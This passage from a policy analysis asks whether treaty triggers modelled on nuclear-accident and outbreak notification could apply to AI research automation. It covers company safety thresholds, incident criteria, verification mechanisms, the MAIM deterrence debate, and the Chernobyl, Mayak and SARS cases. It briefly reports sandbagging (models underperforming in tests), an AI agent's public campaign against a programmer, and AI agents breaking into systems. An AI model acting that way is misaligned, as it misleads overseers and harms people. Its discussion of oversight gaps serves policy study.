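For the group, the same chip saves ten times as much, so buying enough chips to be safe is worthwhile even when the range is 100 wide. When the range is wide, each player's interest therefore differs from the group's. The theory predicts that cooperation will survive at a range of 10 and collapse at 20, and the results came close to that.

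| Threshold, in chips | Width of the range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

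The results in the first and last rows exactly match those of the 2012 paper, which suggests that both papers report the same groups. The two papers should probably not count as independent confirmations.

Uncertainty might also shrink as a danger comes closer. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round version in groups of six. Some groups began with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240 and received a surprise warning at the start of the sixth round. A warning that narrowed the range to $108 to $132 raised contributions in the remaining rounds. Seven of those ten groups would have met a threshold of $120, compared with three of the ten groups that received no warning, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. A warning that narrowed the range only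 to $84 to $156 had no significant effect.

Nobody can state even a range for the level of AI research automation at which danger begins. Returns to AI-driven research may be so low that progress fades, and then no level of automation would set off an intelligence explosion. The experimental evidence suggests that fear of a threshold nobody can locate is unlikely to restrain competing states by itself. But the experiments are a loose guide to diplomacy, because the players all faced the same loss and learned what the others had contributed. States in an AI race may expect to gain by going further than their rivals, and they can hope to do so undetected. Both differences seem likely to make cooperation harder.

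The action line differs because the parties to a treaty choose it and can make it as exact as they like. An exact line gives everybody a focal point, but it doesn't change the underlying danger. A state that goes slightly past the line runs only slightly more risk than one that stops in time, so it has little to fear except the reaction of the other parties. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, agreements need their own penalties. They point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A chosen line across a continuous process can presumably coordinate states too, provided that crossing it is penalized.

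### What happens when event rules meet a standing condition

People writing rules for reporting AI incidents have already faced this problem with other kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues drew on public health, finance, aviation and existing AI law to assemble eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them like a flow chart. The first two cover whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within scope. Under the third, the assessor immediately escalates a few grave types of incident, even if no harm has happened yet. The rest cover links to earlier incidents, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

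The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the answers changed.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by a China-linked group using Anthropic's coding tool; mass production of sexualised fake images with the Grok chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the deliberate seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda |
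| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public campaign against a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting, which was outside the scope; an AI company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear onset, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. The espionage campaign, for example, went straight to escalation. The criteria were harder to apply to harms that accumulate. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have met the severity test. The incident qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let the assessors treat the images as a group.

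Psychological harm was also difficult to cover with an event trigger. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such harm is always present and always international, so it permanently meets the tests for spread and cross-border effect. A rule that fires whenever those tests are met would fire constantly, and its alerts would soon stop being informative. Officials could exclude such conditions, but they would then get no warning of a risk they consider a priority.

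The test has weaknesses as evidence. The same team wrote and applied the criteria, and no separate panel judged which incidents deserved escalation, as one did in the validity study of Annex 2. According to the paper, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached the required severity level in any single category, yet both escalated on severity once the assessors looked at them in aggregate. Other assessors might well have decided differently. The dilemma about standing conditions does not depend on those scores, though, because it follows from how the rules work.

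None of the ten incidents involved AI research automation, but the same dilemma applies to it. A treaty could require notice whenever AI systems contribute to AI research. They already do so every day at the leading laboratories, so the duty would apply constantly and other states would learn nothing from each new notice. A treaty could instead require notice only when AI systems do the research without people, but a company could avoid that duty indefinitely by keeping one person in the process.

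AI research automation differs helpfully from a constant background harm because it rises. A clause with a threshold between the two extremes would not be triggered at first, but would be once automation reached that level. It would then remain satisfied, so a further rise from 60% to 95% would trigger nothing unless the drafters had added more thresholds. Gomez and colleagues' main suggested remedy is to react to abnormal changes in a condition instead of its presence, which requires agreed categories and a reliable baseline before anyone can set a tolerance.

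### The search for a difference in kind

Drafters could avoid choosing an arbitrary level if AI research automation had a natural boundary, and the most popular candidate is full autonomy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. It describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and imagines its owners making 10,000 copies. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

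The distinction is easy to grasp in the abstract. The trouble is that a laboratory could get most of the speed without crossing the boundary. Suppose that AI takes over 90% of the work on a project and does it 100 times faster, while people do the other 10% at their old pace and nothing else causes delay. The project then takes about 11% of the original time:

$$0.10 + \frac{0.90}{100} = 0.109$$

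The project finishes roughly nine times faster, even though people still do a tenth of the original work. The danger that Hendrycks and colleagues associate with recursion comes largely from speed, and on these numbers most of a tenfold acceleration would occur while the research was still "AI-assisted". Real projects have other bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips, but those would also slow a fully autonomous laboratory.

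Another attempt uses human approval as the boundary. In March 2024, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

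A research manager might oversee AI agents that propose 40 experiments a day, write and run the code, and draft plans for the next model. Each proposal needs her approval. She used to read them, but they were nearly always sensible and there were too many, so she now approves every one unread. Her approval is explicit and recorded, and she assists in the sense that nothing runs until she clicks the button. The laboratory has not crossed the red line, but the research would proceed in exactly the same way if a script clicked the button.

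A strict reading of the red line has the opposite defect because it would make many routine uses of coding agents violations. If an agent fixes a bug in a training program overnight and nobody approves that particular fix, an AI system has arguably improved another AI system without explicit approval.

A treaty could define real approval by requiring the manager to read each proposal, be able to explain it, spend a minimum time on it, or reject some proposals. These requirements would all be improvements, but each is a matter of degree. She may read half of a proposal or understand most of it, so the drafters would again have to choose a numerical threshold. An agent that starts a training run after someone has refused permission for it clearly lacks approval under any definition. A treaty could safely prohibit that, but the prohibition would not apply to the manager's systems, which are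 obedient.

Clymer and colleagues offer more detailed criteria from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They define two thresholds. At the first, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A laboratory crosses it when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This test is useful because it measures dependence on AI instead of counting lines of code. But no company will lay off half its staff to run the test, so the answer would have to be an estimate. It would also depend on how the company organises its work. A laboratory with many underused engineers could cross the threshold earlier than a lean one with the same AI systems, because laying off half of its staff would reduce its productivity less.

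The second threshold is a point at which AI agents could improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. The paper explains each of these terms:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use to train a model at the time.
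- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

This threshold comes closer to a difference in kind, since it describes a process that can nearly sustain itself. It is also a prediction about what agents could do over the following year, and Clymer and colleagues do not propose a metric for it because the relevant evidence is hard to specify in advance. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are mainly useful as deadlines for preparation, since Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the necessary safety practices need more than two years of work. A vague threshold can serve that purpose fairly well, because a company that may cross it in 2028 or 2029 should start preparing in 2026 in either case.

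### Company thresholds and the cost of confirmation

The leading developers have had to set some threshold in writing, and they have mostly done so by comparing either the AI system with a human researcher or the pace of progress with that of an earlier period.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level requires stronger security. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company stated that the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August the company was applying its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a forthcoming model.

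The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 also had two levels for AI research. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind set similar levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Compared with human researchers | Compared with an earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
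| Anthropic, 2025 versions | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast, than in 2020 to 2024 |

The thresholds that compare AI systems with people are matters of degree, though they sound like yes-or-no tests. A system will manage some of an entry-level researcher's tasks before others, so somebody has to decide how many failures are compatible with "fully automate". OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist has the same problem, and the framework doesn't name a test for it.

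Thresholds that compare rates of progress are explicitly continuous. They measure what matters in an intelligence explosion, but a rate can only be measured over a period. An assessor has to wait for enough improvement to accumulate, divide it by the time it took, and then work out how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff. OpenAI requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts "several months", presumably so that one lucky breakthrough does not halt the company.

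That waiting period has a price, as *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out. Suppose that "several" means six months and that progress goes straight from its old pace to exactly five times that pace. By the time the company can confirm the speed-up, AI has advanced by

$$5 \times 6 = 30 \text{ months}$$

at the old rate. The critique rounds this to about three years. Six of those months would have passed anyway, so the extra progress is 24 months. OpenAI's own illustration of a fivefold speed-up is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in just four weeks. Six months would hold six such steps, with a seventh under way, before the duty to halt began.

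Assuming that the pace jumps suddenly and then stays constant probably makes the lag look shorter than it would be. If the pace instead rose evenly from one to five times the old rate over the preceding six months, it would average three times that rate and add another 18 months of progress. AI would then have made four years' worth of progress in a single year. And if AI is speeding up its own development, there is little reason for the acceleration to stop at five times the old rate.

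A lower multiple shortens the lag. With a twofold speed-up, like those in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds, six months of confirmation would allow 12 months of progress at the old rate. But a smaller speed-up is harder to distinguish from measurement error. An estimate by the research group Epoch, cited in the critique, of how fast developers are making the first phase of training more efficient has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a roughly threefold spread on a trend that is better measured than most. An assessor cannot avoid both false alarms and long delays by adjusting the multiple alone.

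OpenAI's framework does not rely wholly on the slow test, because the superhuman research scientist is meant as a leading indicator, though that indicator would have to work without an agreed test. The critique would replace both indicators with a time horizon of two months, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary but argues that committing to it in advance is still valuable. This is close to Schelling's reasoning. With a continuous quantity, the exact position of the line often matters less than everyone knowing where it is before anyone reaches it.

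### A single smallpox case and a sudden jump

Outbreaks also grow gradually. Ebola spread through West Africa for months before the international declaration of August 2014, and no natural boundary separated one week's cases from the next. Governments still use a trigger for outbreaks, so one could object that gradual change alone doesn't make a trigger unworkable.

That is true of declaring an emergency, but even a gradual epidemic is made up of discrete cases, and for a few diseases the first case is enough. WHO certified in 1980 that smallpox no longer existed in nature. A single confirmed case today would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, been released deliberately or survived somewhere unnoticed. Going from no cases to one would be a difference in kind, whatever happened next. The importance of an influenza case depends on the strain, since one more patient with an ordinary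 seasonal strain means nothing, but one with a new subtype could be the start of a pandemic.

AI research automation has no equivalent first case to wait for, because cases have already occurred. There is also no laboratory test that would identify dangerous automation from one example. An experiment that an AI system designs and runs by itself might be an isolated case or one of thousands that week.

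A short list of events that trigger a response the first time they happen would still be useful for related dangers. One of the criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues, modelled on the smallpox rule, calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm results, when an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights escape or are stolen, or a developer loses control of a system. Each of these events can be dated, and one is enough to trigger escalation. Drafters can easily undermine such a trigger by requiring harm. California's law on frontier AI, according to the same paper, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. But even a well-drafted list would not solve the main problem, because a company could automate all of its research carefully, with permission and without an accident, and set off none of these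 triggers.

The opposite objection is that AI progress might not stay continuous. A new training method might produce a model that can carry a research project from idea to result when its predecessor could not. Premise 3 would then be false when it mattered most, and a treaty could use that jump in capability as its trigger.

Such a leap would have an onset, but not necessarily a visible one. A serious release of radiation sets off instruments in other countries, and people with a dangerous disease turn up at hospitals. A new capability has no outward sign until somebody gives the model a task that requires it. The developer's tests may be too easy to show how much has changed, or the developer may not test the relevant skill until weeks after training ends. The model may also do worse in tests than in real use, which is known as sandbagging and which OpenAI lists among the areas that need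 more research. Investigators might later be able to trace the leap to a particular training run, but a treaty's time limits could start only once somebody had noticed the leap, and the developer would be the first in a position to do so.

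## What outsiders can detect and what can be hidden

According to Premise 2, treaty triggers work because parties other than the one responsible can observe the trigger fact. "Observe" here covers three separate abilities: detecting that something has happened, attributing it to a source, and getting the source to admit it. For example, everyone in a block of flats can smell smoke on the stairs, but they may disagree about whose flat it comes from, and the smoker may never admit it.

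Other states that detect a release can protect themselves even before they know which state caused it. Tracing the release to its source tells them which state owes them a warning. They need that state to admit the release to get information that only it has, such as how much material escaped and whether more is coming. The treaty duties to notify depend mostly on this admission, because the responsible state decides whether its own release meets the test for notification.

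### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on 26 April 1986, when it was still the evening of 25 April in Sweden. Sweden's part in the discovery is well documented. *Accident and immediate consequences*, a chronology by the anti-nuclear group WISE, puts the first alarm at the Forsmark power station at 09:00 Chernobyl time, or 07:00 in Sweden. An interview in the Kyiv Post gives a time within minutes of that. Most of the later times come from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

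| Swedish time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 23:23 | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 27 April | 25 to 49 | Radiation starts to rise at some automatic stations in Sweden |
| 28 April, about 07:00 | 56 | Monitors at Forsmark sound the alarm |
| About 10:00 | 59 | The radiation institute hears of it |
| 12:15 | 61 | Sweden's defence research institute hears of it and analyses an air filter from Stockholm |
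| About 13:00 | 62 | The defence institute reports a list of possible Soviet sites |
| 19:02 | 68 | Soviet television announces the accident |

Detection was slower than it needed to be. The contaminated air reached Sweden on 27 April, but nobody began systematically collecting readings from the automatic stations until the next day. The alarm at Forsmark came from a routine check of people passing through the gate. The plant's managers at first suspected their own reactors and sent most of the staff away.

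The Swedes took about six hours from the alarm to trace the release to the Soviet Union. The mix of radioactive substances on the Stockholm filter showed that a reactor had failed somewhere. The weather service calculated every morning where Stockholm's air had come from, and that morning's path led back over Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Chernobyl was one of five Soviet sites on the list of possible sources, but Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania, which was much closer.

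The Soviet Union took another six hours to admit the accident. Soviet officials initially denied it to Swedish diplomats, then admitted it when Sweden said it would file an alert with the IAEA, according to Wheat & Tares' *Chernobyl and the Burden of Responsibility* (2020). That source is a blog, so the details of the exchange are less certain than the timing. The television announcement lasted 20 seconds. Christensen (1986) reported from Moscow the same day, in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, that nobody could independently assess the number of casualties. The Soviet authorities had begun evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat 31 hours before the broadcast, so they already knew the accident was serious.

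Sweden was partly lucky to have the right equipment. It had built its automatic stations around 1960 to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and the defence institute sampled the air to check that other countries were observing test bans. Neither network was meant to detect foreign reactor accidents, but both worked because fallout is much the same whatever produces it.

### The ruthenium release of 2017

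Europe had a much denser network by 2017. On 2 October, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal group of laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Nuclear fission produces this radioactive isotope, and European air normally contains no detectable amount of it. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported it later that day. The concentrations were harmless but at least a hundred times the minimum such laboratories can typically measure.

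*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, compiles more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 measurements of ruthenium that had settled on the ground or come down in rain. The data came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

The best evidence of the cloud's direction came from Romania, where dozens of stations take several samples a day. Those in the east found ruthenium on 29 September, and the front then moved west. Many stations detected it at once, so the cloud was already about 600 kilometres wide and must have started far away. Weather models traced the air over one Romanian town back to the southern Urals in Russia, where it passed close to the Mayak nuclear complex on about 25 September.

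A damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances, but the filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium. That suggested a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel, as Mayak does. Russian officials had proposed that the source was a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, but that would have left more ruthenium on mountain tops than in the valleys, and there was less. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, later found that the stable ruthenium on a filter from Vienna matched used fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses, from a Russian type of civilian reactor.

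The IAEA asked 43 states for data and possible sources. All sent data, but none declared an accident. Rosatom, the state corporation that runs Mayak, denied any incident in 2017 and again in 2019. It argues that a release of the estimated size would have set off the plant's alarms and contaminated its workers. It also says an independent laboratory tested 250 workers and found nothing. The ground evidence near Mayak is fairly thin. A French organisation took eight soil samples around the site and found an abnormal amount of ruthenium in one, which Masson and colleagues accept is not enough to identify the source.

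The Russian Academy of Sciences set up an international inquiry into the 2017 radioactive plume, which met twice in 2018 and reached no clear conclusion. A French nuclear safety official who presented evidence to the inquiry told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members disagreed (*Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, 2019). When Hopp and colleagues published their results in June 2020, no country had accepted responsibility.

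The IAEA has not rated the accident's severity, because it waits for a state to report an accident first. The French official thought this one would have reached level 4 or 5 on the agency's seven-level scale. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia might not have broken the notification convention, because the release was too weak to harm anyone abroad.

The case gives Premise 2 only partial support. Outsiders detected the release within about a week and gathered strong evidence of its origin, using instruments outside Russia's control. But the steps that depended on Russia's own account, including establishing the cause of the accident and giving it an official rating, never happened.

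### SARS and the cost of reporting

An outbreak usually takes longer to cross a border than a radioactive cloud does, because an infected person has to travel first. The first known cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. Officials there knew by January that they were dealing with an unusual pneumonia, but under Chinese regulations an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

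Rumours of the outbreak reached outsiders before China reported it. On 10 February 2003 WHO's office in Beijing received an email about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong, and a question about it appeared on ProMED, a mailing list where doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. It had no legal duty to report them, because the international rules of the time did not cover new diseases.

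On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Doctors there had no reason to protect the reputation of officials in Guangdong, and they reported what they saw. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

Even then, officials in Beijing continued to conceal cases. In early April the health minister said the city had 12. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the press that one military hospital alone had 60. On 20 April the government removed the minister and the city's mayor and raised Beijing's official count almost tenfold, to more than 300. By then outsiders had known about the epidemic and its origin for weeks, but they had needed a whistleblower to learn its size in the capital.

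Governments hide outbreaks partly because reporting them can damage the economy. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in seafood exports and tourism after reporting cholera in 1991. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and other countries began suspending flights from southern Africa within about two days. The bans in effect penalized South Africa for detecting and reporting the variant, which Dutch laboratories later found in samples taken before the announcement.

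A simple calculation shows how this incentive depends on what outsiders can see. Suppose that trade and travel bans would cost a government $B$, and that an early report would bring outside help worth $H$. If the government stays silent, outsiders discover the outbreak with probability $p$, and it then suffers the bans anyway, plus a further loss $S$ from having lied. Reporting is cheaper than hiding if

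$$B - H < p(B + S)$$

Suppose the bans would cost a government $10 billion, the help it gets for reporting is worth $1 billion, and being caught hiding would cost it another $3 billion in lost trust. Reporting then costs $9 billion, while hiding costs $13 billion multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the government should report if that chance is above about 69%. If the chance is only 20%, the penalty for lying, here the loss of trust, would have to exceed $35 billion for reporting to cost less than hiding.

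The calculation omits deaths at home caused by the delay, which should favour reporting, and local officials' fears for their careers, which often discourage it. But it does explain why governments become more honest as a disease spreads. Each new case is another chance for someone to carry the disease abroad, so $p$ rises as an outbreak continues. A government that stays silent is therefore mostly delaying disclosure, at the risk of a larger epidemic.

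### What AI work leaves in view

AI development also leaves traces, some of them large.

| Trace | What outsiders may learn | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who has bought advanced chips, and roughly how many | A company preparing a new cloud service |
| Power draw | How large a data centre is and how hard it is working | A rise in demand from customers |
| Buildings | Where the data centre is and whether it is growing | Any large computing business |
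| Hiring | Which skills a laboratory wants and who has joined it | Ordinary growth, or cuts to save money |
| Released models | What the laboratory could do some months earlier | Good work by human researchers |

Outsiders can't tell from a data centre's chips, electricity use or satellite photographs whether it is automating research or serving customers, because the two uses involve nearly the same computation. Suppose a company runs 50,000 copies of a coding model in one building. On Monday, all of them fix software for banks and shops. On Tuesday, half of them switch to designing and analysing experiments for the company's next model. The chips and the building stay the same, and the electricity bill hardly changes. Only the copies' tasks and the destination of their results differ, and outsiders can't see either.

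Someone with access to the machines might be able to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, since the two load the chips differently. This would not be enough to show whether a company is automating its research, because automated research involves both. The AI agents that write the code are finished models, and the experiments they start often train new ones. A company that only serves customers also trains models from time to time.

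Some AI research is small enough to hide completely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, would provide. Eight H100s draw a little under 6 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

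Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to advance the frontier has to test them at scale. Thousands of AI systems doing research would also need a lot of chips. Large-scale automation would therefore probably require a data centre that outsiders could see, but it would look like any other data centre.

Hiring becomes a less reliable sign of a secret AI project as AI research is automated. A secret project now needs human experts, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands, and rivals may notice when several of them stop publishing or change jobs. A laboratory whose research staff are mostly AI systems needs to recruit fewer people, so rivals have fewer of these changes to notice.

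Released models offer the most direct evidence of capability, but developers decide when to release them. If new models started arriving much faster, outsiders could reasonably suspect that AI was doing more of the work of building them. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could space out its releases and use its better models internally.

### Checking from the inside

Since outsiders can see so little, most proposals for verification depend on inside access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the agreement on superintelligence described earlier. Scher, who works there, catalogues 28 mechanisms governments could use to check that others were obeying the agreement's restrictions on research. Eight are for finding or preventing covert projects, 12 are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five are for checking how declared chips are being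 used, and three are meant to stop dangerous systems and knowledge from being developed or spreading.

They differ greatly in how soon anyone could use them.

| Mechanism | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering | Straightforward to set up | Somebody has to know about the project and talk, or leave evidence |
| Signed statements by several employees that no banned research is under way | Straightforward and cheap | Useless against a highly competent cheat |
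| AI review of a laboratory's code and research documents | Similar tools exist for finding bugs | Inspectors must be sure that the review covers everything and that nobody has fooled the reviewing AI |
| Monitoring of the requests that AI systems receive and the answers they give | Companies already screen for misuse | Proving to outsiders that the monitoring is complete |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Needs substantial research | Covers only the chips that inspectors know about |

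Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for paying whistleblowers. It gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

For declared laboratories, Scher prefers automated checks, which can report a suspected violation without revealing the company's secrets to inspectors. Resident auditors are another option. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a legal right to inspect may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and none ever has.

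One clever way to detect cheating relies on the cheat's need for computing power. A covert team might discover a better training method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large data centre to train a powerful model with that method. If inspectors review the code of every big training run in the monitored data centres, they could notice a method that nobody has published or declared. To avoid detection, the team would have to give up most of its advantage or build a large data centre in secret.

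Secret data centres are the hardest problem in the catalogue, and Scher doesn't claim to have solved it. They become harder to find once AI systems can do research, because a covert project then needs only chips, whereas before it also needed rare human experts whom investigators could search for. A project with few human staff will probably also produce few whistleblowers, which weakens one of the two methods that Scher rates most highly for finding it.

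One advantage of automation for inspectors is that monitoring an AI system around the clock raises fewer privacy objections than reading everything an employee writes. In a laboratory that had agreed to inspection, the records of its AI agents' activity could be more complete than anything an auditor could learn by watching people.

The catalogue surveys possible mechanisms, which Scher ranks by informal judgement without testing them. It does not settle which research an agreement should ban or how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Scher also notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, which makes it hard to certify that a permitted model cannot do research. Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify such restrictions and gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

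A trigger based on the level of automation would also need different information from a ban. An inspector needs to find only one forbidden experiment to show that a ban was broken, but to apply a threshold, the inspector has to see enough of the whole laboratory's work to estimate what share of the permitted research AI is doing. A whistleblower who reveals a secret project can show that a ban was broken, but probably can't say whether 40% or 60% of the work there is automated.

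### The dispute over deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that rival states should deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that seemed about to produce a decisive advantage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their main example of something that would justify acting on the threat is an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. The proposal is in effect a trigger with no treaty and no neutral party to decide when it has been met, so it depends on what each state can see of its rivals' research.

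Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will not see enough of each other's AI progress. They would mainly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are poor proxies for it. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead, which could start a conflict. States could also miss a better algorithm that needs no new buildings. Arnold's example is R1, a model released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed it at much lower cost than its American rivals. R1 surprised senior American officials, who presumably had better sources than the public.

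Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying on those sites could raise tensions, since an agent checking on a rival's progress can easily steal its methods too.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises a related objection to the red line itself. Each new AI model speeds up researchers only a little more, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but the threat works only if the state making it can tell when the other has crossed the line, which requires inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to detect, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, and accepts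 that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Rivals who cannot see each other's projects will be frightened and may attack early either way, and MAIM at least adds communication, transparency and verification. They also dispute the claim about speed, saying that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They do not accept that deterrence needs an exact line either. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them.

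The first reply is a fair defence of MAIM compared with having no plan, but it includes the concession that rivals may not know what is happening, which is what matters for a trigger. The argument about speed helps only if somebody notices the recursion near its start. If it takes a year and the rival learns of it in the tenth month, two months remain. Vagueness is also easier to tolerate when the event is conspicuous. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down a national power grid, and only what happens next would be unclear.

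The best argument for visibility is that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get at their information, a claim Hendrycks and Khoja make in passing. If so, the major powers may already have a good idea of how much research their rivals have automated. This would satisfy Premise 2 in a way, although a government that learned something by spying may be unwilling to show its evidence to a treaty body or its allies.

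Laboratories are also trying to end this kind of visibility. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires stronger security once a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement. Better security keeps thieves away from dangerous models, but it would also make a laboratory harder for other states to observe just as its research became worth watching. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could take as a drastic escalation, which may be difficult to reconcile with keeping the models from criminals.

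### How long a secret can last

For decades, the Soviet Union hid a worse accident than the ruthenium release. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak complex. Masson and colleagues recount that the explosion contaminated a strip of land more than 100 kilometres long and forced the authorities to move over 10,000 people. The strip lay inside the Soviet Union, and although Western intelligence agencies picked up hints, the public abroad heard little until an exiled Soviet scientist described the disaster in 1976. The government did not acknowledge it until 1989.

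The authorities were at least as secretive about Chernobyl in 1986, but fallout reached Sweden and exposed the accident in less than three days. Physical spread seems to account for much of the difference between the two cases. It also ended the secrecy over SARS, but this took months because the virus had to travel with people. States will try to hide nuclear accidents and outbreaks, just as companies may try to hide what their AI systems do. But states usually cannot hide an accident or outbreak for long once radioactive dust or sick travellers reach countries where they don't control the instruments or the hospitals.

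When a company uses AI for research internally, the evidence stays on its own computers. An AI agent reads files, runs an experiment and saves the results, all on the company's hardware. If the agent does this a thousand times as often next month, there will be a thousand times as much evidence, but it will still be inside the company. Some related events do reach outsiders, as when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but only when something goes wrong.

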